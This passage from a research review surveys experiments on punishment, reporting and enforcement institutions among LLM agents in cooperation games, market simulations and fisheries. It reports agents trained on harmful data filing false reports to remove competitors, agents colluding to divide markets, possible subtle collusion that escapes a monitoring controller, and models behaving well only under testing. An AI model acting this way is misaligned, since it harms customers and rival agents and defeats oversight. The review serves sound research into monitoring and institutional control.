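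The model's least supported assumption is that people who see enforcement work become better enforcers. The Harvard experiment gives it some support, but the inspection experiment found no direct effect, and the Kuba study suggests that people may leave enforcement to the state. If the weaker authority in the table also caused 8% of the community to stop punishing well each year, this would cancel the whole benefit of its fines, and the community that starts at 70% would decline just as it does without an authority.

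## Punishment among language-model agents in cooperation games

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions towards a goal. Researchers can have such agents play the same games as people by describing the rules in text and asking for a move. They can also restart a game repeatedly with identical players, which is impossible with people. Experiments with these agents could therefore show more clearly than human experiments whether punishment works only in groups that start above some tipping point. But so far, few experiments have compared the same agents with and without punishment.

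### Three models in a donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) made an early claim that punishment helps AI agents only if they already cooperate. They used a donor game with twelve agents, each starting with 10 units. In every round the computer pairs the agents, and one agent in each pair can give units to the other, which receives twice as many. The same two never meet again, so an agent benefits from giving only if later donors reward it. Donors can do so because they see what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what its partner in that round had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

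After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents advance to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and then write their own. Each population ran for ten generations on a single model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o), with five runs per model. Average earnings rose reliably over the generations only among the Claude agents.

In a second version, donors could also pay one unit to take two from the recipient. With this option, Claude agents ended up richer on average than without it, Gemini agents ended up much poorer, and GPT-4o agents ended up about the same. Vallinder and Hughes do not find this very surprising. They argue that a model unable to sustain cooperation by refusing to give to stingy agents is unlikely to make good use of costly punishment either, which is close to the amplifier view.

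The Claude result is weaker than it looks because Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o and 14.29% for Gemini. Five runs contain about 7,200 encounters, so the Claude agents punished about four times in total. Punishment can work as a threat, as it partly did in Zurich, but the students there also carried it out.

Chance could also explain the higher average. Even without punishment, three of the five Claude populations learned to cooperate and two did not. With so few runs, one or two more lucky starts could have made the difference. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a certain level of cooperation at the start. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its units on average, and in the other two it gave 44% and 47%. This looks like a tipping point, but the evidence is weak, because even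 if the starting level made no difference, the three successful runs would have had the three most generous starts one time in ten.

The losses among Gemini agents are easier to explain. When a donor spends one unit on punishment, the recipient loses two, so the population loses three in total. Frequent punishment therefore makes the average agent poorer unless it leads to a lot of extra giving.

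Costly punishment also has little use in the donor game, because donors can already punish at no loss to themselves by refusing to give. The information donors have matters more. Cooperation among Claude agents grew less when Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only one step of the record instead of three. With one step, a donor cannot tell whether an agent refused to give because it was stingy or because its partner was.

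Newer models replaced all three long ago, so the ranking is only of historical interest. The same caution applies to most of the later studies.

### Models that choose their group

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Erfurt experiment with AI agents. In each game, seven copies of one model played 15 rounds with the original endowments and prices. Each round, the agents chose between the sanction-free group and the sanctioning group, which again allowed both rewards and punishment. They saw anonymous results from earlier rounds but could not talk to each other. Some models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

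The table shows averages over all rounds. The last column is calculated from the published contributions and total earnings. Before any sanctions, agents in this game earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token they contribute. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so any shortfall from that amount must come from punishment.

| Model | Contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Tokens lost to punishment per agent and round |
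|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 3.7 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 2.1 |
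| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o agents contributed about two thirds of their tokens but hardly punished. The o3-mini agents at medium reasoning effort always joined the sanctioning group but contributed only about half of their tokens. Joining a group that can punish, punishing, and contributing were therefore separate behaviors in these models, whereas in Erfurt they occurred together.

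Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that every model rewarded more than it punished, while the Erfurt students punished 1.66 times for every reward. But a low ratio of punishment to reward does not always mean little punishment. In each round, Llama agents lost about 4 tokens to punishment, which implies that each sent roughly one punishment token and 17 reward tokens. Most of the rewards cancelled out because the agents were paying each other. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

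The study's main claim is that reasoning makes models free-ride. This fits o1-mini, which gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, often with the explanation that this maximised its own payoff. The claim fits o3-mini less well, because its contributions rose with reasoning effort. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in their training could be responsible for the free-riding.

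This design cannot show whether punishment raises contributions. Every run offered the sanctioning group, so there is no run without punishment for comparison. Agents also chose their own group, and those that joined the sanctioning group may have contributed anyway. Any difference between the two groups could also be due to rewards rather than punishment.

The best evidence on whether fear of punishment kept contributions up comes from runs that changed its strength or cost. When each punishment token took away one token instead of three, Llama agents contributed 18.8 tokens, almost exactly as before. When the punisher paid three tokens instead of one, they contributed 18.5. If they had been contributing out of fear of punishment, at least one of these changes should have lowered their contributions noticeably. The o1-mini agents contributed 6.1 tokens with the weaker punishment and 3.3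 with the more expensive one, compared with 5.4 originally. These were single runs, so small differences are not meaningful, but the Llama agents at least seem to have contributed for other reasons.

### Mixed groups and scripted punishers

In most of these experiments, all the players are copies of one model. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) instead put four different models in each group: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The groups played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment, and some could exchange messages.

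With the usual multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum but lowered average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that announced cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. The drop in average earnings must have come from far more punishment when agents could talk, because exploitation only moves tokens between members and higher contributions make the group richer. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, people contributed more and earned more when they could communicate.

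Messages worked better with a multiplier of 4, where agents contributed everything and earned slightly more than without messages. But in a group of four, that multiplier returns each token in full to the agent who contributed it, so there is no free-rider problem because an agent gains nothing by withholding it.

The same study shows how much a few lines of text can change play. Some groups first played games that reward defection, and another model summarized the lessons for them. These groups then earned 154 tokens in the game with punishment, compared with 212 for groups that had played no earlier games. Groups that played the same earlier games but received bland advice instead of the lessons earned 251. In the Harvard experiment, people also carried habits from one game into the next, but here the written lessons lowered earnings, rather than the experience itself. Because every group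 could punish, this study also cannot show what punishment contributed.

Another approach is to tell the agents to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight agents eat out in two groups that split the bill, so each agent gained by ordering an expensive meal at the others' expense. The researchers wrote strategies from Boyd and Richerson's model into the prompts. Moralists, for example, ordered the cheap meal and scolded anyone who ordered the expensive one or failed to scold those who did. The agents followed their assigned strategies, and punishment reinforced cooperation, as the model predicts. The study tests the theory rather than the agents' own conduct, because the researchers chose which agents would punish and used a formula to set how likely an agent was to copy a more successful one.

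### The sixteen-city game with Qwen models

The closest AI counterpart to the sixteen-city experiment appeared in June 2026. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model play the same game with the same payoffs. The sizes range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All six models come from the same developer and were trained in broadly the same way, so differences between them are more likely to reflect size.

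The last column of the table shows how many more punishment points an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means agents punished high contributors more than low ones.

| Size (billion parameters) | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, punishment | Change | Points received per extra token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | +0.07 |
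| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Contributions were slightly lower with punishment at every model size. At three of the six sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low contributors. Andrews found this in none of the sixteen cities when measuring contributions in the same absolute terms. Only agents using the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. For them, each extra token contributed reduced the loss from punishment by 0.25 points, more than the 0.2 needed to make contributing profitable. Agents that responded to punishment should therefore have contributed more, but these agents did not.

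A possible reason is in the prompts, which Teo prints in an appendix. The prompts for choosing a contribution do not mention that others can punish the agent, and the record of earlier rounds lists contributions and earnings but not punishment points. If the agents saw nothing else, they could not anticipate punishment or learn from it, and Teo's result would not show whether punishment deters agents who are told about it. The students in the sixteen cities knew about the punishment stage in advance and saw how many points they had received.

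The same problem affects the finding that agents did not take revenge. Teo found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it sent in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12), but an agent cannot retaliate if it does not know it has lost points to punishment. Teo also points out that some models punished high contributors in the first round, when no agent could have been retaliating. This is true of the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the 7-billion model punished *low* contributors more in the first round and switched to high contributors only later.

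The evidence on whom agents punished is more useful, because the agents did see the others' contributions before deciding. Teo treats it as a secondary result that needs replication. The direction of punishment changed with size, and its strength changed with the word used for the penalty. The program also recorded a zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded. The study is a working draft by a single author.

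Even the fall in contributions may be mostly noise. Teo gives no margin of error for it. Changing only the prompt's name for the penalties, from "points" to "punishment", raised the 14-billion-parameter model's last-round contributions from 5.9 tokens to 10.7, a difference more than twice the largest change in the table.

Teo contrasts the fall among AI agents with a rise of about 12 tokens among people, but that figure comes from places where punishment worked well. A small fall would be unremarkable compared with the results from Athens or Riyadh.

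Among people, punishment stops contributions from declining, but the Qwen models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose without it, so there was no decline to stop. The agents did take some account of one another. When Teo told the largest model how much others would contribute, it promised 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens for each extra token, about as much as human conditional cooperators do. The 1.5-billion-parameter model promised only 0.12 to 0.23 more. Teo concludes that the models choose a level of contribution to suit the kind of game they are in, and then largely stick to it.

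### Rulebooks with and without punishment

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) examined whether agents would adopt punishment as a rule of their own. Six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the group. An agent could spend up to three tokens on punishment, and each token spent took three from its target. After every ten rounds, the program removed the poorest agent.

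Some groups played without a rulebook. Others started with a blank one, and every ten rounds each agent could propose up to two amendments, which all the agents then voted on. A third set of groups received a finished rulebook from a search program. The program had a language model repeatedly rewrite the rules, tested each version in the game and built on those that scored best. The final rulebook told agents to contribute all 10 tokens, to announce that they would do so, and to spend one token punishing a player who had contributed less in the previous round.

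The researchers then reduced the value of contributing but left the finished rulebook unchanged. They scored each group on its earnings, its members' survival and the harm members did to each other. The highest score achievable in practice was about 0.6.

| Value of the pool per token contributed | No rulebook | Rulebook by vote | Rulebook from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
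| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The rulebook from the search did best when contributing created value and worst when contributing destroyed it. If six agents each contribute 10 tokens and every contributed token becomes 0.75 tokens, each agent gets back 7.5 and would be better off keeping the 10. Groups that wrote their own rules knew what a contribution was worth in their game and did better.

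This resembles the harmful norm that Melbourne students enforced in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, but punishment probably played no part here. An appendix defines harm in the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and the harm score was zero in every run. The main text defines harm as free-riding within teams, but by that definition a score of zero would mean that agents with the finished rulebook never free-rode and so had nobody to punish. The agents seem to have simply followed the instruction to contribute. Niranjani and colleagues credit the punishment rule with much of the rulebook's success, but they did not test the rulebook without it.

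The other main finding is that, in 30 runs, no group that voted on rules proposed costly peer punishment. Ten of those runs were public goods games, ten took place in a small grid world where agents could attack or steal, and ten were a trading game that offered no way to pay to harm someone. The finding therefore rests mostly on the ten public goods runs, which used one model.

Niranjani and colleagues found that in 29 of the 30 runs, the final rulebook included a penalty, such as an automatic deduction for agents that contributed too little. They suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. Their count points to another explanation, which is that the agents were willing to adopt penalties but left it to an authority to impose them. Herrmann's team recommended roughly this arrangement for modern societies. Nothing in the program carried out the automatic deductions,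 however, so each agent could decide whether to comply.

The agents also had a selfish reason to punish, since paying one token to take three from a rival would have helped an agent avoid being the poorest. People punished one another to get ahead in the competitive game studied by Paál and Bereczkei, but by the appendix's measure no agent in the public goods game punished anyone. This could reflect restraint, or the model may have overlooked the option.

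### Do models differ in the way societies do?

The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-OSS-120B, released in 2025, and there seem to be no published results on punishment among models released in late 2026. Any comparison with human societies therefore applies to older models rather than current ones.

Under the same rules, Claude populations did better with punishment and Gemini populations did worse, much as punishment helped students in Boston and not those in Athens. Some Qwen models punished high contributors, while one mostly left them alone. The resemblance to human societies is superficial, and it is weak evidence that each model has something like a national culture that punishment brings out.

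But students in the sixteen cities cooperated at fairly similar levels until they could punish, whereas models differ a great deal from the start. In the donor game, Claude cooperated much more than GPT-4o before punishment was available. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which the most cooperative of 25 models cooperated forty-eight times as much as the least cooperative. Much of the variation between models is therefore unrelated to enforcement.

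Differences between models also seem less stable than those between societies, so a label that describes a model's behavior in one game may not fit its behavior in another. Several experiments with different designs found antisocial punishment in Russia. Among six Qwen models, all from the same developer, it appeared at one size, was absent at the next and reappeared at the one after that. Wording matters too. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, the share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, though this was in a single run.

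A group of seven copies of one model may also lack anything like the minority of punishing contributors who set the standard in Erfurt. Teo found that raising the randomness of a model's answers only spread them around a single typical choice, whereas people fall into distinct types. Mixing models and settings brought the variety of choices closer to the human level. Running more copies of one model gives a more precise estimate of its average, but the model still counts as one case in a comparison of models, just as Boston counts as one city however many students take part.

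No one has measured the models' existing norms either, although these are what punishment is supposed to amplify. Herrmann's team could compare antisocial punishment with surveys of what citizens condemn. None of the researchers in these AI studies asked the models, before play, which contributions were acceptable or whom it was right to punish. Teo found that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions affected its first contribution more than any other setting did. Such fine-tuning may be the closest equivalent to a human upbringing, but a higher contribution does not show that a model disapproves of those who give less.

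In the sixteen-city game, students in Melbourne contributed least without punishment and gained most from it. No published experiment has found a language model that behaves this way. GPT-4o agents did poorly in the donor game and little better when they could punish, and o1-mini agents mostly stayed out of the sanctioning group. Perhaps punishment helps only AI agents that cooperate anyway, but the one experiment that copied the sixteen-city game could hardly have shown otherwise. It apparently never told its agents that they could be punished.

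## Do enforcement institutions for AI agents need good norms first?

In the games described so far, researchers gave agents a right to punish and observed how they used it. A company that runs a platform for AI agents can also decide who may accuse an agent, who checks the accusation, and what happens to an accuser who was wrong. In 2026 several teams tested such institutions, mostly with small or mid-sized models rather than the strongest available.

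### What takes the place of civic norms

The civic norms score is based on surveys of whether people condemn acts such as fare dodging. No such survey exists for AI agents, so researchers need a substitute. They can vary a model's disposition through training, the instructions from its operator (the person or firm deploying it), or the share of agents in a population that follow the rules.

Instructions are the easiest to change but the least reliable. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes tasks in which agents were told to cooperate and could help one another without giving anything up. Some models withheld help they could have given. A small payment for sharing information improved their behavior, while models that had failed through incompetence did better with more explicit instructions.

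Researchers can also ask agents what they think is right. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent privately reported what it thought others typically contributed and what it thought was socially acceptable. Agents came to agree more closely on what was typical than on what was socially acceptable. But having to answer these questions made agents contribute more in all four models tested, by between 0.6 and 1.4 tokens out of 10.

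### Reports that remove their target

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) uses three simulated environments to study what happens when agents can report each other for breaking rules. In the first, agents advertise products on social media and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users, under rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and the chatbot whose answer more users prefer wins the round. The third is a fishery, where agents share a lake whose fish population recovers slowly and collapses if they catch too much. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds.

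Half of the agents in every population were good and half were bad. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt created bad agents without telling them to misbehave, by training copies of a Qwen model on harmful advice and insecure code. None of this training material was related to advertising, chatbots or fishing. They trained the good agents on sound advice and secure code. In other runs, they created bad agents with prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system.

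The simplest institution removed any agent that another agent reported, without checking the report. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The bad agents, which were trained on harmful material, broke the rules more often than the good ones, and in the advertising and chatbot environments they also filed many false reports. As a result, the institution removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Only the bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to get rid of competitors. Such false reporting is a new form of antisocial punishment that requires less sacrifice, because an agent lost nothing by filing a false report.

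In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent reported mostly accurately. An advertiser gains when any competitor disappears, honest or not, but a fisher loses when others take too many fish. Even a selfish fisher therefore has a reason to report the worst offenders and leave restrained fishers alone. Similarly, people in the weakest-link game in Valencia rarely punished high contributors once nobody could profit from giving less than the rest.

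However, the fishery result depends on how the agents became bad. Agents that had merely been prompted to win at all costs filed false reports there at a very high rate, and most agents were gone within three rounds. A shared interest in the fish protected good agents only when their competitors took it into account instead of attacking everyone.

After each run, a language model judged which agents had broken the rules, and a more expensive judge agreed with its verdict on 81–89% of agents. The cheaper judge tended to miss violations, so some reports that counted as false may have been true. Ye and Steinhardt may also have overcounted wrongful removals, because they counted an agent as good if it broke no rule during the run, and a bad agent removed in the second round had little time to break one. This overcount may be largest under the simplest institution, which removed agents fastest.

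### Keeping score of the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other institutions. In the first, a small, cheap language model checked each report and removed the target only if the report seemed true. The second also removed any agent whose report failed the check. The other two kept a reliability score for each agent, based on how many of its past reports had passed.

Under the last institution, an agent with *v* accurate and *f* false reports has the score

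*reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 1.5 × f × (f + 1)).*

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When it reports someone, its score is added to a running total of suspicion against the target. The checker looks at the case only when that total reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough. The agent's score falls to 1/3 after one false report, 1/6 after two, and less than 1/10 after three, so its reports soon add almost nothing to the total.

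The penalties escalate because each false report adds more to the denominator than the one before. To keep its score at 2/3 or above, an agent needs 6 accurate reports in total if it has filed one false report, 18 if it has filed two and 36 if it has filed three. It could therefore file only five false reports in its first hundred, and a shrinking share after that. The simpler reliability score replaces the last term with *f* alone, so the agent would need only two accurate reports for each false one and could file 33 false reports in every hundred.

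The table shows how well each institution distinguished rule-breakers from other agents. A score of 1 means the institution did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Institution | Advertising, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishery, trained | Advertising, told to misuse reports | Chatbots, told to misuse reports | Fishery, told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
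| Every report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Reports are checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Checked, and false reporters are removed | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

The best institution wrongly removed about half as many agents as the simplest one while catching violators at the same rate. Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of environment and bad agent. Every institution had the same agents and the same share of bad ones, so this is good evidence that rules matter when norms are held constant.

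The best rule still depended on the kind of bad agent. Removing false reporters worked best when bad agents had been instructed to misuse the system, because they filed so many false reports that they exposed themselves. When chatbots had become bad through training, this rule did worse than chance, because good agents sometimes made honest mistakes and were removed for them. The reliability score is gentler, since a false report only reduces the weight the institution gives to that agent's reports. A platform that doesn't know which kind of bad agent it faces would do better with the reliability score.

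The exact scores are uncertain. Under escalating penalties, trained agents in the advertising environment scored 2.76 in the main experiment, which averaged eight runs per setting, but 3.40 in a smaller experiment with four runs per setting. Fifteen rounds are also too few to show the main advantage of escalation, which is that it prevents agents from mixing false reports with accurate ones indefinitely.

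### How many bad agents can an institution bear?

If enforcement needs good norms first, it should fail once the share of bad agents is high enough, and better rules should change the share at which it fails. Ye and Steinhardt's experiment can't show whether this happens, because they kept the share of bad agents at half throughout. They varied the number of agents, how many posts each agent saw, the amount of training and the underlying model. False reporting changed little with the number of agents.

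A rough calculation shows why the share could matter a great deal under the simplest institution. Suppose each good agent files one accurate report per round, each bad agent files one false report, and every report removes a different agent. If *b* is the share of bad agents, they disappear faster than good agents by a factor of

*((1 − b) / b)².*

When half the agents are bad, the two groups disappear equally fast, roughly as Ye and Steinhardt found. When a quarter are bad, bad agents disappear nine times as fast as good ones, and when three quarters are bad, good agents disappear nine times as fast. If agents file fewer reports when they have fewer targets, the factor is three instead of nine. Either way, unchecked reporting strengthens the majority, as the amplifier view predicts. An outside checker should reduce the majority's advantage, but it still depends on good agents to bring cases,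 so it would have few witnesses if very few agents were good.

One experiment did vary the share of bad agents. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) put 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 in a market with three goods. Each agent could produce only one good and gained only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen told the agents in the prompt that they had no loyalty to anyone and should maximise their own earnings.

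The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight arrangements. After every 50 rounds, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, until these made up 47% of the market. The table shows what the average honest agent earned in each block of 50 rounds under five of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | No cheats | 18% cheats | 31% cheats | 47% cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 |
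| Outside regulator with fixed penalties | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 |
| No institution | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 |
| Complaint court | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 |
| Peer punishment | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 |

Under peer punishment, agents could give up one unit to take three from another agent, which is the usual ratio. Peer punishment did worst even before any cheats arrived, when honest agents earned about 41% less than they did with no institution. It also did not become more harmful as cheats spread. Honest agents earned 129 fewer units than in the market with no institution in the first block, then 135, 137 and 123 fewer. If peer punishment works when most agents behave well and fails when they don't, the loss should have started small or negative and grown.

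The outside regulator was most useful in markets with many cheats, which is the opposite of what the amplifier view predicts. It made no difference when there were no cheats, but put honest agents about 13% ahead when cheats made up 31% or 47% of the market.

These results come from a single run of each arrangement, and chance could have produced much of the ranking. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market, the first version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, and the most damaging version lowered them by 13%. If attempted sabotage can appear to raise earnings by 14%, differences of that size between single runs don't mean much. The losses from peer punishment and the complaint court are larger, but Ng and Shen's explanations don't account for them. They write that agents left punishing to others, and that the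 filing fee and the fines for false complaints discouraged agents from using the court. But if nobody had used these institutions, the agents should have earned about as much as they did without them.

The test also differs from the human case in two ways. The cheats followed a fixed program, so no penalty could have deterred them. Ng and Shen also added cheats without removing anyone, so the honest agents always had 17 other honest agents in the market and could learn from experience whom to avoid. A population with few honest agents might behave differently.

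In a smaller test, Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four of the twelve agents with new ones whose initial standard for an acceptable contribution was half the usual amount. Five rounds later, the difference between old and new agents had almost disappeared if the replacement came after 20 rounds, but some remained if it came after 10. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that an older norm resists disruption better, which supports the amplifier view. But the newcomers opposed the norm only mildly and soon moved towards the group's standard. The agents also couldn't fine each other, although they could rate each other and avoid those they rated badly.

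### Penalties from a fixed controller

The outside regulator in the market was adapted from an institution in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) designed to stop companies run by AI agents from colluding. In that setting, cooperation between the agents is the offence because it harms their customers.

Two agents each run a firm that can sell two products. In every round they decide how much of each to produce, and the price of a product falls as their combined output of it rises. The firms can raise their profits by dividing the market, so that each produces mainly one product and faces little competition. Agents in earlier experiments had learned to do this without being told to collude and without being able to talk to each other.

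Bracale Syrnikov's team compared firms under no rules, firms whose prompts banned collusion, and firms subject to a controller. The controller is an ordinary program that monitors public figures such as quantities and market shares. When it finds signs of collusion, it moves a firm step by step from a warning to a fine and then to suspension. Firms can work their way back to good standing. The rules are public, and the controller can impose only the penalties they list.

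Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules and 5.6% of runs with the controller. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the result does not depend on one model.

The reasoning behind the controller leaves norms out altogether. Collusion stops paying when

*p × S ≥ G,*

where *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to penalties, *S* is the expected loss from them and *G* is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding brings in 100 and the controller catches it a quarter of the time, the expected loss has to be at least 400. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that this can work on agents that care only about profit and would collude if nobody stopped them.

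This is the strongest evidence among AI agents that enforcement can create good conduct, and it resembles New York's success in curbing diplomats' illegal parking. In both cases the offence was visible, the enforcer came from outside, and the penalty hurt. The controller reduced collusion but did not end it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), the average fell from 3.1 to 1.8, which is close to "moderate". The researchers measured collusion from the same kind of market figures that the controller monitors, so agents that colluded in a subtler way might have escaped both the controller and the researchers' measure.

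The failure of the written ban shows that an instruction is a poor substitute for a norm. Norms could still be useful, since an agent trained to avoid collusion might have behaved differently from one that had only read a rule against it.

### Agents that write their own laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write their own controller's rules. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish per round. An agent that fell short and had no savings left was permanently eliminated. Agents could propose laws written as short computer programs, which a checker tested. If a majority voted for a law, the program carried it out in every later round. Laws could cap catches, fine agents, move resources between them or expel a member.

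This goes further than Niranjani's experiment, where nothing enforced the rulebooks. Rehm ran the fishery five times with each of eight models from four companies. A run counted as a success if the community lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

When the lake could supply 50 fish a round and the agents needed 35, the success rate rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. This 22.5-point gain would be statistically significant as a single comparison, but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. When the supply was just enough for everyone, the success rate was 5% with or without laws. When it was 28 fish, too few for all five agents, the rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them, which is no real difference.

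Self-government helped only where the agents were already doing fairly well. But the same models took part in each version, and the communities differed in their supply of fish rather than their norms, so this result does not clearly support the amplifier view.

In the version with too little food, the agents wrote laws that might have saved the rest of the group by expelling a member, but they seldom passed them. Across all three versions, they approved only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the agent to be expelled. Rehm then varied how the ballot presented one such law. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named a victim and 55% when the expulsion lay in the future. In a separate test, adding one sentence raised agents' willingness to expel themselves from 2.5% to 91%. If the wording of a question can change an agent's norms this much, a designer can't rely on those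 norms to stay fixed when building an institution.

When one agent could pass laws alone, every proposed expulsion went through, but the success rate was only 15%, not significantly better than with voting. Starting the community with 100 fish in a common store raised the rate to 27.5%, mostly because agents shared out the fish and had no need to expel anyone. Expelling a member to save food is not punishment, since that member may have done nothing wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether agents can agree on painful rules than of whether they would punish cheats.

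### Who argues that AI agents need norms first?

Researchers who design outside controllers for AI agents tend to think that enforcement institutions don't need good norms first. Bracale Syrnikov's team argue that training can fail unnoticed and that a model may behave well only during testing, so a platform should make good conduct benefit agents whatever their goals. *CoopEval* (2026), a comparison of institutions for agents in social dilemmas, calls its approach "morality-agnostic" and aims for cooperation even among fully selfish agents. Ng and Shen report that every model tested in *CoopEval* defected without an institution, and that binding contracts and mediators worked best. This is the creator view, that enforcement can create cooperation, although its supporters have mostly given up on peer punishment.

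The case for norms comes from the limits of contracts. Ng and Shen describe a proof by Huang and colleagues (2026) that when contracts can't cover every situation, no institution can get selfish agents to the best outcome for the group. Agents that also care about the group's welfare can reach it. The argument is sound, but the shortfall with selfish agents may be small. Huang and colleagues also made their agents care about the group by telling them to in the prompt, and the written ban on collusion shows that such instructions may achieve little when money is at stake.

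Ye and Steinhardt emphasise rules, and they describe their own institutions as useful only if the designer expects agents to exploit them. Ng and Shen conclude something similar from the success of their mediator, which carries out both sides of a trade so that neither can cheat. They recommend preventing bad conduct over punishing it afterwards. Agents used the mediator for 58% of trades, and it worked without anyone making accusations. Not every kind of misconduct can be prevented this way. A platform can hold goods until both sides deliver, but it can't block a misleading advertisement unless something recognises it as misleading.

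The experiments fit the norms-first view only when agents punish or accuse each other and nothing checks them. Institutions have worked with half the agents bad, or with every agent selfish, when a program outside the population did the checking or the punishing.

### Norms that arrive with the agents

Civic norms in human societies take decades to change, and nobody knows how to create them deliberately. But a developer can train a disposition into a model before releasing it, and every copy will have it. If good norms have to come first, establishing them should be much easier among AI agents than it was in Athens.

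Training agents to behave better may also make their reports more accurate. In the experiments on people, inspections made participants more generous without making them clearly better at punishing. In the advertising environment, Ye and Steinhardt found that doubling the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led good agents to file more accurate reports and bad agents to file more false ones, though neither group had seen any examples about reporting. Good behavior and good enforcement may therefore be more closely linked in language models than in people. But the same result shows that bad dispositions can also spread easily, since a developer who trains a model on bad code is unlikely to expect it to start accusing its competitors.

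Trained norms also have to survive competition between operators. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for social dilemmas, with instructions to be either altruistic or collective, or selfish. They then simulated 512 users who copied higher earners' choices. In larger groups, selfish instructions took over and everyone ended up worse off. In their public goods game, the pool doubles before the group shares it, so a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. None of these games included enforcement. Even if a platform admitted only well-trained agents, their operators could later instruct them to be selfish unless doing so left the operators worse off.

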